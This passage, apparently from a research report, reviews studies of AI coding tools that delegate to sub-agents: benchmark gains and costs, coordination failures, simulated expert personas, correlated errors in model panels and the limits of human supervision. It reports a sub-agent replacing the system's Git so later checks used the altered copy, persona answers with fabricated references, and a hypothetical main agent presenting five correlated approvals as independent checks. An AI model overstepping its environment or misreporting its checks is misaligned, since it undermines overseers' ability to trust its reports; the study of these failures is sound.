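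The share of tests passed also reflects progress on unfinished tasks. Averaged over the three tools, sub-agents lowered it by 8.3 points on RepoZero, left it unchanged on NL2Repo, and raised it by 1.2 points on ProgramBench and 4.3 on LoopsBench. The results were better on benchmarks whose tasks require more code, so larger jobs seem to benefit more. But the benchmarks also differ in other ways, and the 4.3-point gain on the largest jobs is modest.

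A small bug fix leaves little work to divide among sub-agents. Barbaste and colleagues note that Mini-SWE-Agent, a harness of about 100 lines with no sub-agents, has self-reported SWE-bench Verified scores in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, although the scores being compared are all self-reported and come from different models.

How Li and colleagues turned on sub-agents probably also matters. They used the ultracode setting, which favours workflows. With it, Claude Code's average time on SWE-bench Verified rose from 17.5 to 27.8 minutes, and its token use doubled. The 24-point fall may therefore reflect workflows that the task did not need, and it might be smaller for a user who lets Claude decide when to delegate.

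### Tokens, time and cost per solved task

Sub-agents raised total token use to 1.41 times the single-agent level in Claude Code and 3.31 times in Codex, with Kimi Code in between. The next table shows each tool's total tokens, including those from failed runs, divided by the number of tasks it solved. Li and colleagues report the figures for Codex, and the other two rows are calculated from their averages.

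| Tokens per solved task | Without sub-agents | With sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 7.7 million | 24.1 million |
| Claude Code | 8.4 million | 16.0 million |
| Kimi Code | 5.8 million | 15.5 million |

Even Codex, which solved more tasks with sub-agents, used about 324 million extra tokens for each additional task it solved. Tokens per solved task fell only for Claude Code on LoopsBench, from 217 million to 101 million, because it solved three times as many tasks with 40% more tokens.

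Working in parallel usually didn't save time either. Average run time was longer with sub-agents in 14 of the 15 combinations of tool and benchmark. The exception was Kimi Code on ProgramBench, which averaged about 40 minutes either way. Among the 366 cases that a tool solved both with and without sub-agents, the run with sub-agents was faster in 102, and at least 20% faster in only 46.

### What went wrong

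Li and colleagues also had annotators read all 1,062 runs with sub-agents alongside the matching single-agent runs. Two people labelled each run separately, with good agreement (0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They found 804 coordination failures in 650 runs. Five classes account for nearly three quarters of them:

| Failure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agents wrote to the same or related files without coordinating | 213 | 26.5% |
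| The main agent started too many children for the time available | 154 | 19.2% |
| Children ended before they had finished | 128 | 15.9% |
| One agent's changes to the shared environment affected another | 54 | 6.7% |
| A child failed and nobody took over its work | 42 | 5.2% |

Uncoordinated writes made up 62.9% of the failures in Codex, whose main agent often keeps writing code while its sub-agents work. In more than half of the cases across all three tools, one agent overwrote part of the finished product. Changes to the shared environment could have wider effects. In one Claude Code run, a sub-agent replaced the computer's copy of Git, and later checks used the altered version.

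Claude Code's attempt to rebuild tailspin, a program that highlights log files, shows how delegation can use up the available time. A workflow sent sub-agents to investigate ten areas of the program's behaviour and then started critic agents. At the deadline, the main agent's code would not build. Kimi Code sent 17 sub-agents to investigate the same program but assigned none to rebuild it. Its attempt passed none of the 785 tests.

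*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examines when adding agents stops being worthwhile in web development. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of the work. This measures only efficiency, so eight agents may not produce the best software.

In the seqtk run described earlier, for example, Kimi Code's main agent waited for its whole batch until time ran out, and children ended before they had finished. The submitted program built, but the child responsible for seq, the command that transforms sequences, had never written its file, so a test that called seq returned "unrecognized command". The program still passed 21% of its tests, far above Kimi Code's ProgramBench average of 1.7% with sub-agents.

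Failed work that no agent took over sometimes did less damage. In one Claude Code run, a rate limit stopped a sub-agent that was looking for inputs that would break the new program. The main agent neither restarted it nor did the search itself, yet the program still passed 147 of 148 tests. In another run, Claude Code finished a Rust port and then, close to the deadline, began a ten-minute wait for a sub-agent whose work it no longer needed, but all 39 tests passed. The 650 runs therefore include some in which poor coordination did not harm the result. There is also no comparable count of single agents' mistakes.

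Yan expected most trouble to come from children that lacked context or made conflicting decisions. But incomplete instructions account for only 23 of the 804 failures, and missing agreements about how two parts should fit together for another five, or 3.5% in total. Overwritten files and bad timing were far more common, and a harness can reduce both with worktrees and deadlines that the main agent can see. The 3.5% is probably too low, because a decision that nobody wrote down is harder to spot in a transcript than an overwritten file.

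### When sub-agents helped

Li and colleagues then examined 131 pairs of runs in which the one with sub-agents did better or finished much sooner. Three situations recurred.

In the first case, the sub-agents had clearly separate tasks and the main agent combined all their work. When Kimi Code rebuilt justext, a library that extracts text from web pages, eight sub-agents handled supporting files and checks while the main agent wrote the core algorithm. The time fell from 734 seconds to 468, and both versions passed every test.

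Sub-agents also helped by attempting the same problem in a different way. Codex's main agent and a sub-agent each wrote a replacement for the Halite game environment. The main agent combined the sub-agent's map with its own message handling, which was better than the sub-agent's, and the result passed 292 of 391 tests. A single agent working without sub-agents produced a program that did not build, so it passed none.

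The third benefit came from independent checking. On a set of security exercises, a sub-agent investigated the cryptography while the main agent wrote the rest. The sub-agent found a mathematical requirement that the main agent needed for its attack on reused random values. The version written with sub-agents passed all its checks, but the single agent's version did not.

Because Li and colleagues chose these pairs for their good results, some of the differences are bound to be due to luck. A second attempt by the single agent might have produced a Halite program that built. The examples show how sub-agents can help, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

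### How much one run per task can show

Codex solved 71 of the 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with sub-agents and 71 without them. It solved nine tasks only with sub-agents and nine others only without. Some of these 18 results would probably have changed in a rerun with the same settings, but with only one run per mode, there is no way to tell which.

Li and colleagues argue that such randomness is unlikely to change the overall trends. They point out that Codex's LoopsBench results without sub-agents were close to those in the original LoopsBench study, and that repeated attempts in that study gave stable trends. This is reassuring about Codex without sub-agents, but it is weaker evidence about runs with sub-agents, where small differences in timing can determine which sub-agent's version of a file is kept.

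The evidence that sub-agents raised Claude Code's score on LoopsBench is much weaker than the evidence that they lowered it on SWE-bench Verified. On LoopsBench, Claude Code solved four tasks with sub-agents that it failed without them, and no tasks showed the reverse. If sub-agents made no difference, four changed results would all go the same way by chance one time in eight. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 29 tasks only without sub-agents and five only with them, a split that is much less likely to be chance.

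Time limits also affected the results. On ProgramBench, Claude Code and Kimi Code averaged between 38 and 41 minutes in both modes and passed fewer than 2% of the tests. Codex took about 25 minutes and passed more than half. Most of the Claude Code and Kimi Code runs seem to have reached a 40-minute limit before they had a working program, so they provide little evidence of what either tool could build with more time. A fixed limit most disadvantages tools that plan for a long time before starting the first sub-agent.

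Finally, with one model per tool, nobody can tell whether Codex did better with sub-agents because of its design or because GPT-5.4 coordinates well.

### A second study without the tight deadline

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) addresses several of these weaknesses. In the November study, Codex could work on each task until it judged the task complete, for up to four hours. One sentence in the prompt allowed the main agent to delegate but did not require it. The researchers drew 30 random tasks each from NL2Repo and ProgramBench and scored the code every five minutes, so they could compare one agent with a group at equal time and at equal cost.

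| Benchmark and model | Tests passed by one agent | Tests passed with sub-agents | Cost compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |

The gains all go in the same direction but are small. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs of the same set-up on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average. More than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain came from a single task, where the score rose from 13.0% to 87.7%.

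At equal cost, the single agent did at least as well. After spending $3 on a ProgramBench task, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 67.6% of the tests on average, while the group had not yet produced a program that passed any. A group whose sub-agents used a cheaper model scored below the single agent on both benchmarks and still cost more.

The results on speed were better than in the October study. Codex finished NL2Repo tasks in 19 minutes with sub-agents and 27 without. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.6 Sol, sub-agents made almost no difference, because the tests can pass only once the main agent has joined the parts into one program.

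### What else could produce the same gain

On sixteen hard ProgramBench tasks, sub-agents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 8.8 points on average. Lyu and colleagues found that a single agent tended to stop as soon as its own checks passed, even if those checks were narrow. On a database tool called atlas, the single agent stopped with 47% of the hidden tests passing, while an agent working with sub-agents reached 77%. The single agent reached 75% after the researchers added a short instruction to try all the original program's commands before writing anything and to check each one at the end.

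Across the hard tasks, that instruction raised the average score by 6.7 points for 50% more money. Sub-agents raised it by 8.8 points for 275% more. The median gains were smaller, at 1.3 points for the instruction and 4.9 for sub-agents, so a few tasks account for much of the instruction's average gain. The instruction didn't help GPT-6.1 Sol, which already worked for longer before stopping.

Starting with an empty context window also helped. The researchers let single agents work on three hard tasks for 8 to 12 hours, then either continued the same conversation or started a new one with the existing code. The new session made faster progress over the first hour in all six comparisons. This supports the argument that a long conversation slows an agent down, but also shows that a single agent can get some of the same benefit without sub-agents by starting a new session.

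Groups also divided their code more finely than single agents did. On delta, a program for viewing differences between files, the single GPT-5.6 Sol agent wrote all 7,728 lines in one file. The group wrote 22 files and scored clearly higher, even at equal cost. A separate control suggests that the instruction to split the work into modules explains at most a quarter of the group's lead after four hours. But more files do not always mean better code, and this comparison covers only one task, with one run per setup.

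Groups broke working code more often in these long runs. While rebuilding a compiler called solar, the main agent added a rule that rejected any text in quotation marks followed by a line break, which is the form of every import line in the language. The agent ran 27 checks afterwards but didn't notice the problem, because all of them used one-line programs.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that sub-agents help less as models improve, because the average gain on the sixteen hard tasks fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 and then 2.8 with the later models. But ten of those tasks were also in their random sample, and there the median gain grew from 2.0 points to 5.6 and then 8.4. With so few runs, neither trend is well established.

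They also ran Claude Code with Opus 5.5 on ten of the ProgramBench tasks. Sub-agents raised the average score from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost. Opus started at least four sub-agents on each of four tasks, and three of those tasks accounted for nearly all the gain. On the other six it started two at most, and the scores hardly changed. This selective use may be why scores didn't fall sharply in this newer test as they did under ultracode, though the model and the tasks were different too. On ten NL2Repo tasks, the runs with sub-agents scored slightly lower because of a single task.

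It is also unclear which tasks benefit most. Lyu and colleagues cite a team led by Keenan Samway that built its own group of agents and ran it on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. That team saw the largest gains on the easy tasks.

### Earlier results on older models

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four ways of organizing a group of agents. It kept the amount of computing roughly equal by giving each agent in a group fewer steps than the single agent. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

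On SWE-bench Verified, a single agent solved 52.2% of the tasks on average, and every kind of group did worse. In relative terms, the best group scored 2.1% lower, and agents that never communicated scored 14.9% lower. Each model attempted only 20 tasks per design, so the 2.1% difference comes to about two attempts out of 160. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, independent agents scored 1.7% higher than a single agent, and a group with a central coordinator scored 19.2% lower.

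The differences outside programming were much larger. A coordinated group scored 80.8% higher on financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. Independent agents scored 70.0% lower on Minecraft planning tasks, where each step depended on the one before.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb: extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. It comes from a statistical model in which the effect of adding agents depends on the single agent's score, S, measured in standard deviations from the average:

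```text
effect of more agents ≈ 0.040 − 0.236 × S
```

The effect reaches zero when S is about 0.17, which corresponds to a score of roughly 45%. But the 0.040 estimate is very uncertain (95% interval −0.074 to 0.155), so the true turning point could be quite different from 45%.

The rule still fits the October results fairly well. Excluding ProgramBench, where no tool solved a task, the results cover 12 combinations of tool and benchmark. In the five where the single agent solved more than 45% of tasks, sub-agents lowered the score in three, raised it in one and left one unchanged. In the seven below 45%, they raised it in five, lowered it in one and left one unchanged. Some of these changes are only one or two tasks, and the rule doesn't explain why Claude Code's score on RepoZero fell from 42.7% to 26.7% with sub-agents.

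The best-known earlier study of how groups of agents fail is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It sorts 1,642 records from seven agent frameworks into 14 kinds of failure, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes its three main categories as faults in the system's design, breakdowns in coordination, and missing or incorrect checks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their shares as 42%, 37% and 21%, but these are based on a smaller set of about 200 records, and *Maat* (2026) warns that the percentages have changed between versions of MAST.

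MAST covers frameworks such as ChatDev and CrewAI. Some of the failures it lists, such as losing the conversation history, require agents to share one process. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that these do not occur when each agent has its own context, as sub-agents in coding tools do. These newer tools have other problems, mainly overwritten files and missed deadlines.

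According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues also predicted that better models alone would not remove these failures. The October study supports this so far. Its annotators still found coordination failures in 61% of runs with sub-agents, more than a year after the prediction and with much stronger models.

### The experiment that would settle it

The most important missing comparison is between a group and a single agent that spends the same amount of money well. Anthropic's 90.2% gain on research tasks has the same gap. Lyu and colleagues come closest in their long runs, but on only three tasks. A larger experiment would run each task in four ways, with the same model and harness:

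1. One agent works until it decides to stop.
2. One agent receives instructions to check its work thoroughly and restarts with a fresh context, until it has spent as much as the group.
3. The main agent may use sub-agents when it wants to.
4. The main agent has to use them.

If the third beat the second, sub-agents would be adding something that more money, checking and fresh contexts could not. If it beat only the first, the benefit would come from doing more work in total. Comparing the third with the fourth would show how much harm unnecessary delegation causes.

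Each task would need several runs. If two runs of the same set-up differ by 7 points on average, and these differences follow a bell curve, then running 30 tasks once with sub-agents and once without would leave a margin of error of about 3 points on the average gain from random variation alone. That is more than most of the gains in the November study. Reliably detecting a true gain of 2 points would take about 150 pairs of runs, such as 50 tasks run three times each way. Those pairs would cost about $3,600 at the average ProgramBench costs that Lyu and colleagues report for GPT-5.6 Sol. Very long tasks, where the case for sub-agents is strongest, would cost far more, since one of Lyu and colleagues' extended group runs cost about $500.

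The tasks should include work on existing projects that have no original program to copy, because part of the gain on ProgramBench comes from checking against an original. Hidden tests also show only whether the code works when the agent submits it. In a second stage, other agents and human programmers could add features to the finished code without knowing who wrote it. This would show whether the group's extra files make later changes easier or only add to the reading.

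## Whether simulated domain experts add expertise

Many users give their sub-agents professions as well as tasks. One sub-agent may be told to act as a senior security reviewer and another as a database specialist, and a team building a health app may add a simulated cardiologist. In its August 2025 documentation, Anthropic described sub-agents as "pre-configured AI personalities" with their own areas of expertise and claimed, without giving figures, that detailed instructions for a domain led to higher success rates.

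### What a title changes

In its example prompt for a code-review sub-agent, Anthropic first told the model that it was a senior reviewer with high standards. The rest of the prompt was a procedure for listing the recent changes, reading the modified files and looking for problems such as exposed passwords, duplicated code and unchecked input.

A definition file can change the child's prompt, tools, reference material and model, but it doesn't retrain the model. A child runs on its parent's model by default, so a security reviewer has the same security training as the agent whose code it reviews. Telling a child that it is a cardiologist may affect which parts of its training it draws on, but doesn't give it any new medical knowledge.

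A simulated expert could still help in four ways. The expert title might bring out better answers, or the sub-agent's definition might include reference material that the model lacks. A narrower task might make the sub-agent look more carefully, and several experts might provide independent opinions. Users often get all four together, so when a "security reviewer" finds a bug, they can't tell whether the title helped.

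### Role labels

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, gave models from four open families 2,410 multiple-choice questions and assigned them 162 roles, such as lawyer and software engineer. No role made the models significantly more accurate than they were without one. Picking the best role for each question afterwards would have raised accuracy considerably, but automatic methods for choosing one in advance often did no better than chance. This may partly explain why assigning roles has a good reputation, since someone who tries several roles and keeps the best answer will see a gain that they can't reproduce.

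*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, December 2025), a study from the Wharton business school, tested expert titles on harder questions. Six models answered 198 PhD-level science questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry, each 25 times per prompt. On the science questions, no expert title reliably improved any model's accuracy, even when the title matched the subject. The only significant gain there came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child, which the researchers attributed to a quirk of that model. On the other questions, expert titles helped Gemini 2.0 Flash by up to 9 points but none of the other five models.

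An expert persona that doesn't fit the question can do harm. When assigned expertise in a different field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in about 10 of 25 attempts, and its refusals usually cited a lack of knowledge. A coding sub-agent assigned the role of payments expert might similarly pass over a fault unrelated to payments. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that people had expected personas to help a lot when language models first came out, but "it matters less today".

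Personas improve results on some tests and worsen them on others. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that the extra instructions interfere with recalling facts. But a role can also change behaviour, as a "safety monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests that models refused from 53.2% to 70.9% on one test. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that expert roles often helped or made no difference and only occasionally did harm. Irrelevant details in a persona, such as a name or a favourite colour, frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models.

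The closest evidence on the security reviewer is about writing code rather than reviewing it. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) reports that telling a model to act as a security researcher did not reliably make its code safer. Giving it the output of OpenGrep, a program that scans code for known types of weakness, most consistently reduced the severity of vulnerabilities.

Multiple-choice tests may also miss benefits that appear in longer work. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran real requests in which users had assigned the model a role, both with and without that role. The table shows how the role changed the scores of five of their eight models, in percentage points.

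| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable procedure | Explicit instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 |

In one example, a model had to write a short hospital guideline on acute heart failure without commas and with a title in a set format. The version written "as a cardiologist" had more clinical detail but broke the formatting rules and included a fabricated reference. Ji and colleagues sorted 321 cases of unsupported detail from one model's role-based answers and found that the most common kinds were statistics and the names of people or institutions.

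An AI judge scored the first two columns. AI judges from three other companies also found gains in depth and procedure, and human annotators mostly agreed with the main judge on those measures. The increase in unsupported detail disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length, so it seems to come from longer answers rather than directly from the role. Ordinary software scored the last column, and adjusting for length did not change that result. The study used chat requests, but the same effect would matter in a coding tool, where the delegation message often sets limits such as a maximum length or a list of files to leave alone.

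Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that personas improved format and tone, as rated by an AI judge. They note that personas steered answers towards the kind of structure the judge expected. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports that personas made answers seem deeper but reduced their clarity, and that the gains were closely tied to style. A user who judges a report by how professional it sounds will therefore tend to overrate the simulated expert.

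### Reference material and narrower tasks

A sub-agent's definition can include much more than a job title. The company K-Dense publishes 503 free profession profiles for AI agents, each typically about 2,500 words on a field's methods, tools and common mistakes. *Scientific Agents* (2026), by Timothy Kassis of K-Dense, tested 100 of these profiles with Gemini 3.8 Flash on 4,488 science questions. It compared the matching profile with a plain prompt, the profile's opening sentence alone, a general guide to scientific rigour and the profile of an unrelated profession.

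The matching profile scored 0.6 points lower than the plain prompt on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It also scored 0.3 points below the unrelated profession's profile. Each successful answer cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as with the plain prompt.

The profiles did more harm when the agent had to use tools. On 60 bioinformatics problems, each run three times, the agent solved 46.7% with the bioinformatician profile and 56.7% with a plain prompt. The harness resent the whole profile at every step, which used up the token budget faster. Agents with the profile ran out of tokens or time in 88 of 180 attempts, compared with 61 for the plain prompt. In the first round, agents that finished within the limits did equally well either way. The results cover only one model, but they are more convincing because they count against the company's own product.

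Reference material helps more when it contains facts that the model can't recall. In *mimeo* (2026), Kassis built files from the public work of four well-known experts and asked 20 questions about obscure statements they had made. With the files, Claude Sonnet 5 answered all 20. Without them, it answered at most ten, whether or not it was given a persona. The perfect score means little, since Kassis wrote the questions from the same material as the files. A simple keyword search of that material answered 15 to 17, so the facts mattered more than presenting them as a person.

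Personas written from memory, without sources, also introduced errors. When the model didn't know an expert's position, agents with these personas stated a wrong one in up to four of the 20 answers, while the plain agent never did. Kassis couldn't tell whether the sourced files improved engineering judgement, because the agent found at least 94% of the planted problems in every condition. In a separate check, the agent opened the file on its own in only 5 of 16 runs, so a user who wants a sub-agent to have certain reference material is better off loading it at the start.

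Giving a model a specific procedure can improve its results even when giving it a professional title doesn't. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) compared the two approaches on data-analysis tasks with GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly weak model. The model scored about the same with a professional title as with no role. An expert-guided procedure raised its F1 score, a measure of correct classification, from about 42 on one dataset and 65 on another to above 94 on both. The procedure didn't help with tasks that were difficult for other reasons.

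*LH-Bench* (2026) tested expert-written instructions for turning a visual design into a working web page. The instructions raised the average score, out of 5, by 0.87 in Codex, 0.15 in Claude Code and 0.05 in Google's Gemini CLI. Without them, Codex hardly ever previewed its page and corrected it. The test included only seven pairs of runs, so the differences between tools could easily be due to chance.

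None of these experiments isolates the benefit of a narrower task, because most keep the task the same and change only the prompt. The closest evidence comes from Lyu and colleagues, who raised one model's average score on hard tasks with a short instruction to check every command, without assigning it a professional title. "Check whether each payment request can be sent twice" is probably more useful to a sub-agent than "you are a world-class payments expert", though both use about the same number of tokens.

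### How much a second opinion is worth

Five sub-agents running on the same model can give different answers, because the model's output is partly random. But they share all the gaps and errors from its training. If a software library changed the meaning of a setting after the training data ended, each sub-agent is likely to use the old meaning. They may also receive the same incomplete delegation message.

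Statisticians have a standard way to discount opinions that tend to be wrong together. For n opinions whose errors have a correlation of r, the effective number is

```text
effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)
```

If the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and five opinions count as five. If the five experts are always wrong on the same questions, r is 1 and they count as one. With r = 0.6, the result is

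```text
5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4 = about 1.5
```

Doubling the panel to ten raises this only to about 1.6, and no number of experts can take it above 1/r, or about 1.7.

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from how much an average of votes varies by chance. If a single vote has variance v, then

```text
n correlated votes:   variance of the average = v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n
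m independent votes:  variance of the average = v / m
```

Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number.

The derivation assumes that all the experts are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that each opinion is either right or wrong. The formula doesn't give the chance that the majority is right, which also depends on how accurate each expert is and how hard the question is. And r has to be estimated from similar tasks with known answers, because a model's errors may overlap much more on one kind of question than another.

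The formula suits a vote on whether a patch is safe. It works less well when five reviewers each list possible bugs, because a real bug found by one reviewer is valuable even if the other four missed it. Someone can then confirm the bug by running the code.

### Measured correlations

*Social Chain of Thought* (2026), which describes a system modelled on medical diagnosis, measured how much different roles reduce the overlap in agents' errors. With the model Qwen-2.5-32B, the correlation between errors was 0.690 for two agents with the same persona and 0.648 for two with different personas. The next table puts these and other figures into the formula for a panel of five.

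| Source of the opinions | Correlation between errors | Five opinions count as |
|---|---|---|
| One model, same persona | 0.69 | 1.33 |
| One model, different personas | 0.65 | 1.39 |
| Judges from the same model family | 0.53 | 1.60 |
| Models mostly from different families | 0.39 | 1.95 |
| Judges from different model families | 0.34 | 2.12 |

Using different personas added about 0.06 of an independent opinion. The third and fifth rows come from *SynthAVE* (2026), in which AI judges checked labels for online shopping. The fourth comes from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Rows from different studies are only roughly comparable because the tasks differ.

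Asking a child to look for faults can change its mistakes more than giving it a field of expertise. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert that checked claims against the same evidence. Across six datasets, the errors of the advocate and the domain expert had a correlation of 0.858. For the sceptic and the advocate it was 0.516, though it ranged from 0.288 on one dataset to 0.983 on another. Adding biographical detail is unlikely to help much. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models detailed human profiles and found that the responses fell into clusters instead of showing the range that people show.

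Using different models provides more independence, but less than their number suggests. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, then compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, or 2.16 by a second method that doesn't assume equal correlations. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Almost none would have been wrong if the models had been independent.

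*SynthAVE* reported a better result for a panel. Its 21 judges provided only about as much evidence as 2.6 independent ones, but together they outperformed every individual judge. A panel can therefore be useful even when it provides much less evidence than the same number of independent judges would.

Models' errors may overlap more as the models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third expected from random choice. Models from the same company were more likely to share wrong answers, and so were accurate models from different companies.

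Using models from different companies therefore does not guarantee different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the mistakes of Google's Gemma and the larger of two Qwen models were more alike than those of the two Qwen models. The second check helped most when one model tended not to commit to a verdict and the other usually did, though this pattern comes from only six set-ups.

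### Two well-known panels

Two projects from 2025 are often cited as evidence that simulated specialists work. Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al.) tested a diagnostic orchestrator on 304 difficult cases from a medical journal. The system had to ask for information and order tests, each with a price, before giving a diagnosis. One model played five doctors, each with one job: listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, arguing against the leading theory, watching the cost, or checking for mistakes.

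OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly on its own, using about $7,850 of tests per case. With the panel, it reached about 80% using roughly $2,400 of tests per case. Combining several runs of the panel raised accuracy to 85.5%, with about $7,200 of tests per case. Practising doctors, who were not allowed to look anything up, averaged 20%.

For o3, the five roles mainly saved money on tests, and the higher accuracy came from extra computation. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel, so the procedure probably helps some models plan. But the roles also specified detailed jobs, including one that dealt only with cost. Without a comparison in which the model gets the same jobs but no doctors' titles, there is little reason to think the titles helped.

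The second project, the Virtual Lab, designed nanobodies (small proteins related to antibodies) against newer coronavirus variants. Swanson and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2025. A simulated principal investigator led agents with roles such as immunologist and computational biologist, while another agent criticized their work. A human researcher set the agenda and gave feedback. The agents planned a process that used specialized software to predict protein structures and score possible designs. People then tested 92 nanobodies in a laboratory, and two bound better to a recent variant while still binding well to the original virus.

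This is good evidence that language models can help plan research. It doesn't isolate the effect of the roles, because the result also depended on the protein software, repeated meetings and human guidance. The laboratory tests, which didn't depend on the agents' opinions, showed which designs worked.

### Debate compared with voting

Some panels vote, while others show each expert the others' answers and let them revise. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether seeing other agents' answers helps. Agents reconsidered a question after seeing their peers' answers, only their own earlier answer, or answers to unrelated questions. Seeing only their own answer raised accuracy by up to 18 points, and seeing their peers' answers always gave results within 3 points of that. Most of the models were small, so the difference may be larger with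 current ones.

Debate also made the agents more alike. On difficult arithmetic problems, the answers from 30 agents that debated were only as varied as those from about 1.8 independent agents. For agents that reconsidered without seeing relevant answers from others, the equivalent was about six. That extra variety gives a vote a wider range of answers to choose from, but it doesn't guarantee a better result, because the agents still mostly succeeded and failed on the same problems. Of the changes the researchers tested, only mixing models from different families substantially reduced this overlap.

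When a program can score each attempt, running separate attempts and keeping the best may work better than debating or voting. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compared this method with a group of interacting agents. On a route-planning problem, the interacting group's result was about 5% worse with Gemini and 7% worse with GPT-4o. The advantage depends on reliable scoring, which is easy for the length of a route but hard for a security review.

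### When agreement misleads

Suppose the web shop's main agent starts five simulated experts to review a change to the payment code. In its delegation messages, it mistakenly tells all five that the payment provider ignores duplicate requests. The security, database and payments experts may each approve a retry that charges customers twice. The main agent then reports that all five approved it, which sounds like five separate checks even though they all relied on the same untested assumption.

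Agreement between the experts is least informative when they use the same model, start from the same summary or have seen one another's answers. It can also mislead when the answer depends on recent or local information, such as a new regulation or an unusual server setting. Giving the five experts different titles makes the report look like the work of separate specialists, which hides these problems from the user.

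The most direct check for the payment example is a test that sends the same request twice to the provider's practice system and looks for a second charge. The result doesn't depend on the agents' output. But if the same model writes both the test and a simulated provider, it can build the same mistake into both. Tests that existed before the change, or that use the real service's behaviour, are safer.

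The user can check a factual claim by reading the relevant passage in the provider's documentation or the medical guideline. A quotation in the sub-agent's report makes this easier but doesn't replace the source, since the sub-agent may have left out an exception in the next sentence. In Wang and Mannby's forgery experiment, the errors disappeared once the main agent read the original record itself.

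A model from another company is a useful extra reviewer if it receives the original material rather than the first model's conclusions. Disagreement between the two is a good reason to investigate, but agreement adds less because training may have given both models the same error.

When an error could seriously harm someone, the independent check has to include a qualified person. A cardiologist can examine the patient and ask about what the notes leave out, while five simulated cardiologists have only the text they are given. A security engineer may know that the company's test server behaves differently from the real one. Kassis points out in *mimeo* that much of what experts learn in practice is never written down in public documents. Neither a model's training nor a profile built from public sources is therefore likely to include it.

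## Whether a person can supervise many instances

A qualified person can check an important conclusion, but conclusions are only a small part of what sub-agents produce. Each child also runs commands and changes files, and some of those actions do their damage immediately. Suppose the programmer asks for a new payment library throughout the web shop, and the main agent starts 20 children, the most that Claude Code runs at once by default. With invented numbers:

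```text
Actions to review:  20 children × 60 actions = 1,200
Time needed:        1,200 × 10 seconds = 12,000 seconds = 3 hours 20 minutes
```

Ten seconds is long enough to read a short command but often too short to work out its effects. If the children finish in 30 minutes, together they take 40 actions a minute, and the programmer can review six a minute at ten seconds each. One person working without a break could keep up with three children.

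The programmer could instead check a random sample of 60 actions in ten minutes, but if only one of the 1,200 was harmful, the sample would have just a 5% chance of including it. In practice, the programmer relies on the harness and the main agent to pick out what deserves attention.

### What the user sees

While sub-agents work, Claude Code shows a panel below the input box. Each row shows a sub-agent and the number of sub-agents beneath it, and the user can open a row to see that agent's direct children. The /tasks command opens a separate list, which keeps completed background sub-agents and marks them as done. According to Anthropic's July 2026 documentation, sub-agents that fail drop off this list, so a user who returns after a break may see only successes among the finished sub-agents.

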